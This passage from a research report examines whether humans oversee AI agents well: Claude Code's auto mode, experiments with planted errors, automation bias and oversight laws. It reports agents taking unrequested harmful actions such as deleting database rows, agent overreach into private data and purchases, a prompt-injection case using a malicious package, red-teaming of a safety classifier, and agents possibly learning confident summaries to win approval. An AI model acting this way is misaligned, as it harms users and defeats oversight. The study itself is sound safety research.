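The comparison has a selection problem, because these users or their employers had chosen auto mode. Suppose developers who ship 10 pull requests a week stay in Manual mode and those who already ship 12.5 switch to auto mode. Auto mode users would then ship 25% more even if the setting had no effect. People with many small, routine tasks may also have more reason to switch. A better test would compare the same developers before and after 14 August, when the default changed for users who had not asked for it.

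Pull requests are also a poor measure of finished work, as the study of more than 700 software firms showed. But managers may decide whether to keep the prompts without waiting for a better study. Anthropic, which earns more when agents run for longer, promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models working for hours on large tasks.

### How developers supervise instead

Turning off prompts would matter less if developers checked the agent's work in other ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, before auto mode existed. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

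The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote instructions for it, listed things it must never delete, and agreed on a plan. They split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent, and most never read its reasoning as it worked. Afterwards they reviewed the code and ran tests.

How strictly developers reviewed an agent's work depended on the project. When an agent changed an established codebase that other people relied on, one developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This contrast is the clearest sign in the coding evidence that people supervise more when errors matter more. But old codebases are also complicated, so agents probably make more mistakes in them, which could also explain the closer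 review.

The developers also took shortcuts. Several assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the agent's summary. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". In such cases, people relied more on the agent when they were less able to catch its mistakes.

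Dhanorkar and colleagues note that their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easy to look only at the result. An agent that works overnight leaves far more to review. Adobe and Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, both use auto mode this way, with agents producing finished pull requests that engineers then review.

### Abandoned caution or a change of method

For code that someone reviews before release, the evidence suggests that developers who turn off permission prompts have changed how they control agents, not stopped caring about control. Developers push back on plans, interviewees describe strict review of important code, and these habits existed while prompts were still the default. Review can still prevent harm at this stage, because a bad function in a pull request does none until someone merges it.

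That explanation works less well for actions that take effect immediately. Reviewing the code later won't restore a deleted database or make a leaked password secret again. Developers who use bypass mode outside a container have almost no protection against such actions, and those with a broad allow-rule in Manual mode have little more. In the survey of coding-agent users, developers on higher-stakes systems more often approved actions without close review.

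Auto mode probably tightens control for these users. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have differed, and an AI model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. The comparison is still evidence that switching to auto mode doesn't reduce safety.

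Anthropic concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reads each command. If the most careful users work on the most dangerous systems, a single default for everyone could improve average safety while weakening control where errors do the most harm. Careful users can switch back to Manual, but only if they notice the change and still want the interruptions.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI security, doubts that approving commands is the right way to control agents. He accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe, but he worries about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a project's instructions might tell the agent to install a helper package before running the tests, and the package might steal the developer's data. The install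 command would look routine to a person or a classifier. Willison would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could make such an attack harmful.

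## Experiments on whether human approval catches errors

When a buyer requires a person to approve every large payment, the oversight is nominal if reviewers miss most of the agent's errors, though the buyer seems to be doing what the optimists predict. The requirement can even do harm if the company trusts the agent with bigger tasks because a person signs off on them. Laws that require human oversight also depend on effective reviewers.

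Several experiments have planted errors and measured the share that people caught. In two experiments with coding agents, reviewers missed most of the errors.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

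The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more earlier prompts, that fell to about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop would be due to differences between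 the testers.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It also does not report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in the trial, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a careless approval had no consequences for them. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which is normally a reason to take care. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a bank or a hospital, but it is good evidence that an approval prompt alone doesn't make people read what they approve.

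Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use, which avoids the artificial setting of an experiment. Serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database.

But the figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference. People who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems, and the flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 10 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the systems also flag blocked attempts. Serious harm would then appear in about 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even if the two modes were equally safe.

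### Approving actions that nobody asked for

Some testers may have approved the dangerous command because they didn't understand it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reduced this problem by describing every action in plain language. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

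One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight safe actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
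|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model referred some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private data, although no task required it and the rule would not have interfered with their tasks. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

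The 66.8% somewhat overstates how permissive this group was, because the people most opposed to an action had often banned it and so never saw the prompt. The share of actions blocked doesn't have this problem. After random assignment ended, Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group only, but the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the rule-writing group and the group that approved every action was still statistically reliable.

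The people who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial. It probably helped that the actions were described plainly and that seven of the 18 went too far. Reviewers of real agents seldom get so much practice. Overreaching actions are also milder than dangerous ones. In the same group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

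### Checks that could not reveal the error

Agents make many errors that involve no dangerous command or unrequested action, such as doing an assigned task incorrectly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python each supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automated checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

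Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants obtained evidence that could reveal the defect, but they misread it in five of those.

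A company that judges its oversight by how many tests its reviewers run, or how confident they say they are, could wrongly conclude that it works. Time spent was a better sign of whether participants caught a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skill also seemed to matter, since the six beginners fixed 17% of their defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

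A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If it holds up, a reliable agent is hard to supervise, because each correct result makes the reviewer less alert to the next error.

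### Professionals who see wrong advice

Doctors and bankers also tend to accept wrong output from a machine, despite having expertise that paid testers may lack. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms they rated correctly.

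| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. The AI product was fictitious, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so these percentages do not carry over to hospital practice.

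Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without AI. A doctor who sees the AI's answer before forming a view is therefore not an independent second check. The review adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This is a problem for relying on human approval, because the decisions that are hardest to verify, such as a complicated loan, are often the ones where an error does the most harm.

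The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with those priorities might still catch an error that costs the bank money, but would have less reason to help an applicant who was wrongly denied a loan.

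All three experiments tested advice, where the person still makes the decision. Approving an agent's action requires even less of the reviewer, who only has to let it go ahead. There is therefore little reason to expect automation bias to be weaker when people approve actions.

### Do higher stakes make reviewers more careful?

The optimists' view requires reviewers to catch at least as large a share of errors when the errors would do more harm. People say they would be more careful when the stakes are higher. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would get more checking. Observed behaviour supports the optimists less. In the survey of coding-agent users, developers on higher-stakes systems more often approved actions without close review. Among Yan's participants who approved every action, 12 of 34 let the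 assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it buy $12 travel insurance.

Few experiments have raised the stakes on purpose. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 members of the public to diagnose an invented bone disease from 40 pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. Others read that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and could earn £4.50.

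The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. Participants who took longer were better at sticking to a correct judgement that the AI contradicted, but only when the stakes were low. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because they are less sure of themselves or because they feel it shares the responsibility. The study was small, though, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so the story about the disease may hardly have changed how serious the task felt.

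Two larger projects found that money helps people catch AI errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, using an AI that was nearly always wrong. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. With AI available, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. In two of the experiments, people also asked the AI for advice less often. But people without AI answered about 30% correctly in those two experiments, so the money restored only part of the accuracy lost with AI.

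In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback on each answer raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. That is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, but the feedback may explain much of it, and an underwriter who approves a bad loan may not find out for years.

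The evidence is therefore thin and mixed. All three projects used small bonuses and simple questions, and none had professionals review agent actions that varied in how much harm they could do. The bonuses also went to the person checking, whereas in a company the stakes for the buyer and the reviewer can be very different. A clerk who approves a $10 million transfer usually earns the same as one who approves a $100 refund. A buyer who wants more careful review of the transfer may have to give the clerk more time, a personal reason to find errors, and feedback on missed errors.

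### Fewer decisions, automated checks or engaged reviewers

One proposal is to ask people less often and save their attention for the decisions that matter. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial supports this, as does users' greater willingness to reject plans than single commands. In Yan's experiment, however, the model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who blocked slightly fewer of them than people who saw every action. Participants took only about 11 minutes, so they may not have had time to tire, but the result shows that people can let an overreaching action through even when asked about it.

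Anthropic prefers automated checks, and its trial strongly supports them for dangerous commands. The trial also suggests that human review adds little afterwards, since testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Reviewers might do better if they saw only the few commands the classifier flagged, but the trial did not test that. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

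A classifier that looks for dangerous actions also cannot replace a check on whether the work is right. The billing code that ignored refunds contained no dangerous command. An automated reviewer that compared the agent's work with the instructions might have caught the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent automated judges could have caught many of these errors. However, an AI model classified the runs, and the study did not test how many errors the judges would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

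Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies should invest in the reviewers themselves. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also happens to people who supervise AI agents. They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept.

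The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, rotating staff, and requiring people to do some of the work without AI. They also want companies to plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They recommend automated checks and fewer approvals too, so they agree with Anthropic on more than their paper's title suggests. The main difference is that Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that the classifier catches more than human reviewers do, while Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who only handle exceptions will lose the skill to judge them.

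Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is in progress. They also reject the objection that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such agents and training on human ratings won't produce them if the raters have stopped paying attention. Their paper offers an argument and a list of designs, many from other fields, but does not test whether the full set works for agents. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

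Cost would limit the most demanding of these designs. An underwriter who must decide on a loan before seeing the agent's decision repeats most of the agent's work, which a lender could justify for a few very large loans but not for thousands of small ones. Planted errors are less expensive, but whether they keep reviewers alert depends on how often they appear. If one correct result is enough to make people relax, as the small coding study suggests, planting an error once a week would help measure how often reviewers miss errors but do little to keep them alert.

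## Laws that require human oversight

Some of the caution in surveys and usage records may be compliance with the law. Legal conflicts, for instance, were the most common reason that executives gave KPMG for overriding an AI output. To estimate how much oversight buyers would choose, we need to know how much the law already requires.

As of December 2026, general AI laws require less human oversight than many people suppose. The European Union has postponed the oversight duties in its AI Act, the United Kingdom has loosened its rules on automated decisions, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. European data protection law still restricts decisions made without human involvement, and California restricts the use of AI in decisions about health insurance. Bank supervisors and medical device regulators set further requirements for their sectors.

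### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates or by having a use listed in an annex to the Act. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include robot-assisted surgery, safety components of transport networks, CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring.

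The Act measures risk by the threat to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it largely leaves out the buyer's own financial losses. Suppose a mortgage lender uses one agent to score applicants and another to pay suppliers. The Act lists scoring applicants as high-risk, but not paying suppliers, even if the payments are $10 million. It therefore requires human oversight only of the scoring. The basic inequality implies that a self-interested lender would oversee the scoring too little, while the lender already has good reason to check the payments. Surgery and infrastructure are less clear cases, because accidents there are also expensive for the hospital or operator.

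A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

### What providers and deployers must do

The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, usually the buyer, the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as of July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the Act requires what the optimists expect from the market, closer oversight when the stakes are higher.

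The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
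- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

None of this requires a person to approve every decision. A lender could probably satisfy Article 14 with a system that scores all applicants automatically, as long as trained staff monitor the results, reverse mistakes and can shut the system down. Whether staff catch errors in time depends on the system. Shutting it down can prevent further errors, but does little for an applicant it has already rejected.

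The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But they remain free to organise their own staff, and Article 26 sets no maximum caseload or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender with two well-trained reviewers for 10,000 decisions a day would not break any numerical limit, though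 a regulator might still conclude that the reviewers lacked the necessary support.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how many cases a bank gives each reviewer. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning about the limits of the automated checks.

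The effect of these laws will depend largely on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but only an experiment, such as one with planted errors, can show whether staff would notice when the button is needed.

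### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The oversight duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance were late, member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, but it covers quality management, so companies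 still have no harmonised standard for what effective human oversight involves.

The delay will last longer for some systems. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could exempt an old credit-scoring tool for years. The exemption may matter less for AI agents, because their developers often replace the underlying models.

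European banks welcomed the delay, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. This is only weak evidence that banks don't want to supervise AI. The postponed rules also cover data quality, technical documentation and much else, so a bank could welcome the delay because it reduces paperwork and still keep all its human reviewers.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the amendment as a general pause.

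The delay is a useful test of what buyers want. Many employers and lenders presumably prepared for August 2026, then learned they had another sixteen months. If they went ahead with the human reviewers they had planned, that would suggest they wanted the oversight anyway, or at least found it cheaper to keep than to cancel. If they postponed the reviewers until late 2027, they had planned the oversight mostly to comply with the law.

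### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is refusing an online credit application without any human involvement.

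Companies can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company can get around the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their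 weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

The court disagreed. It held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. "Decision" is a broad term that can include a calculated score, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. Whether the scores significantly affected people depended on how banks used them. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role.

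The court was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court read Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions, so the rule applies even if the applicant does not object. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception, and the German court had serious doubts about the national law that might provide one, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

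The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023), so it is relevant to nominal oversight. If a lender's agent recommends refusals and an underwriter accepts nearly all of them, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. That would extend the ruling, which concerned a score passed from one company to another.

A test based on how often people follow the machine has the same weakness as override rates, though, because a careless underwriter could pass it by overruling the agent at random. The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it, but it does not show whether the signer catches errors.

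### The UK loosens its rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and has now replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed companies to make most significant decisions automatically. The general restriction now mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other decisions, companies must inform people and let them comment, contest the outcome and have a human intervene.

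While Parliament was considering the bill, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove the right to meaningful human involvement in every decision that doesn't use sensitive data. Under the new rules, a rejected loan applicant might get a human review only by asking for one. That costs the lender much less than reviewing every refusal, but it doesn't help applicants who never suspect a mistake.

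A decision counts as automated under the new Act if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies this strictly. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026). The government can also define meaningful involvement by regulation, so the test could later become easier or harder to meet.

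The ICO's work on recruitment is some of the best evidence of what buyers do under such a rule. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported human decisions, but *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were likely relying on fully automated decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement, which was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates.

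The ICO gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Human review of the 9,900 rejections would take 825 hours at five minutes each. A wrong rejection does little harm to the company, which has plenty of other candidates, but it may deprive the applicant of a career. The model of buyers' incentives predicts weak oversight in this situation.

The ICO describes its findings as a snapshot and gives no count of employers, so the findings do not show how common the problem is. The ICO also did not study actual harm to candidates. However, many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting decisions and bringing in a person, although they did not think the rules on automated decisions applied to them.

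Other British figures look more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and only 2% reported no oversight. The recruitment findings are a reason for some doubt about such answers. The ICO also cites a 2024 survey of financial firms in which only 2% of uses with automated decision-making were fully autonomous. The old Article 22 still applied then, so the figure cannot show how much oversight these firms would choose under the new rules.

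### California and Colorado

California has one of the few laws that come close to requiring a person to approve each action. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which took effect in January 2025, an AI system may not refuse, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional has to make that decision. The law does not require the same check when an insurer approves care. Insurers already have a financial reason to catch mistaken approvals, so the law requires human review where a mistake would save them money.

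California's general rules on automated decision technology are looser. The state's privacy agency completed them in September 2025, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about credit, housing, education, employment and health care, but only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

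A business can also stay outside the rules entirely by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers do, as some British employers seem to have done.

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never enforced it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

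Colorado's original AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops that duty and the annual impact assessments, and that each violation of the remaining rules carries a penalty of up to $20,000. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining rules as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

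Colorado's AI law lets people obtain human review of an adverse decision only in some cases and exempts many of the industries most likely to use the technology, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. EPIC also objects that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

The table shows when each law requires a person to take part.

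| Law | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No general approval requirement | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Two people confirm a match, with exceptions | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies | Human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
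| UK rules since February 2026 | Mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions | Human intervention on request |
| California, health insurance | A clinician decides on refusals, delays and changes | Not part of this rule |
| California, automated decision technology | Not required | Appeal to a person, if the business offers it in place of an opt-out |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Not required | Human review in some cases |

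### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Colorado's lawmakers kept human review and dropped the duty of care. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, would probably see this as the wrong choice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 human oversight policies and argued that such policies can do harm.

He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad recommendations, overrule good ones and often fail to correct an algorithm's bias. He concludes that requiring human oversight gives a false sense of security, which helps governments justify algorithms that would otherwise be too flawed or controversial to use. When something goes wrong, the blame also tends to fall on the employee who approved the decision instead of on the officials who bought the system or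 the company that sold it.

Later experiments, including Anthropic's trial and the EU Policy Lab's study, mostly support the first step. The second step depends on what would have happened without the mandate. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 5% of benefit claimants for fraud and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, leaving 3% of claimants falsely accused. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewers protect 2% of claimants from a false accusation. But if the agency adopted the algorithm only because the reviewers made it seem safe, and its staff had previously accused 1% of claimants wrongly, the mandate has tripled false accusations.

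Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice, and the public would have a chance to review and approve that justification. Green wrote about governments, so public approval would be hard to require of a private lender, but it would be easier to require evidence that the lender's reviewers catch errors.

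One reply from defenders of mandates is that newer rules require more than having a person in the process. The AI Act requires human overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, and the ICO and California's privacy agency reject token involvement. These conditions make good oversight possible, but none of the three sets a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch.

Another reply to Green is that the Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data quality. This answers Green only if buyers and regulators treat oversight as one safeguard among several. A privacy specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat it as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once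 a person oversees it.

Green's objection applies less to the British and Colorado rights to human review after a complaint than to routine approval. An employee who approves hundreds of decisions has little reason to suspect any particular one, while someone who handles an appeal knows that the applicant disputes the decision and often has new evidence to consider. But many people never appeal, and some decisions cause harm before anyone can review them.

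### What mandates reveal about demand

A law that requires oversight could be a sign of demand for it, if careful buyers already provide oversight and lawmakers want the rest to catch up. The law could also make up for a lack of demand, if buyers would not provide oversight without it.

Laws that require human oversight probably codify what careful buyers already do for some kinds of harm, and demand more than buyers would do by themselves for others. When a safety component fails in surgery or infrastructure, the result can be ruinous for the organisation using the system, so the AI Act may largely codify what careful operators do. Most of the laws on credit, jobs and insurance concern harm to people who did not buy the system and cannot easily see its mistakes. The ICO found that human involvement was weakest when employers rejected applicants, even though the law at the time restricted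 fully automated rejections. This supports the view that these mandates exist because buyers would not do enough by themselves.

Public pressure may also explain these laws. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. Politicians may respond to that concern whether or not buyers are careful, so the existence of a mandate is weak evidence of what buyers want.

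Most of the surveys and usage records on AI agents come from 2025 and 2026, before the EU AI Act's oversight duties or Colorado's law applied to anyone. Those laws cannot have required the approval steps that companies reported, although some companies may have been preparing for them. Many of the agents were also doing work that the laws don't cover, such as writing software. Much of the reported oversight was therefore voluntary, or was a response to liability, sector regulation or the agents' poor reliability.

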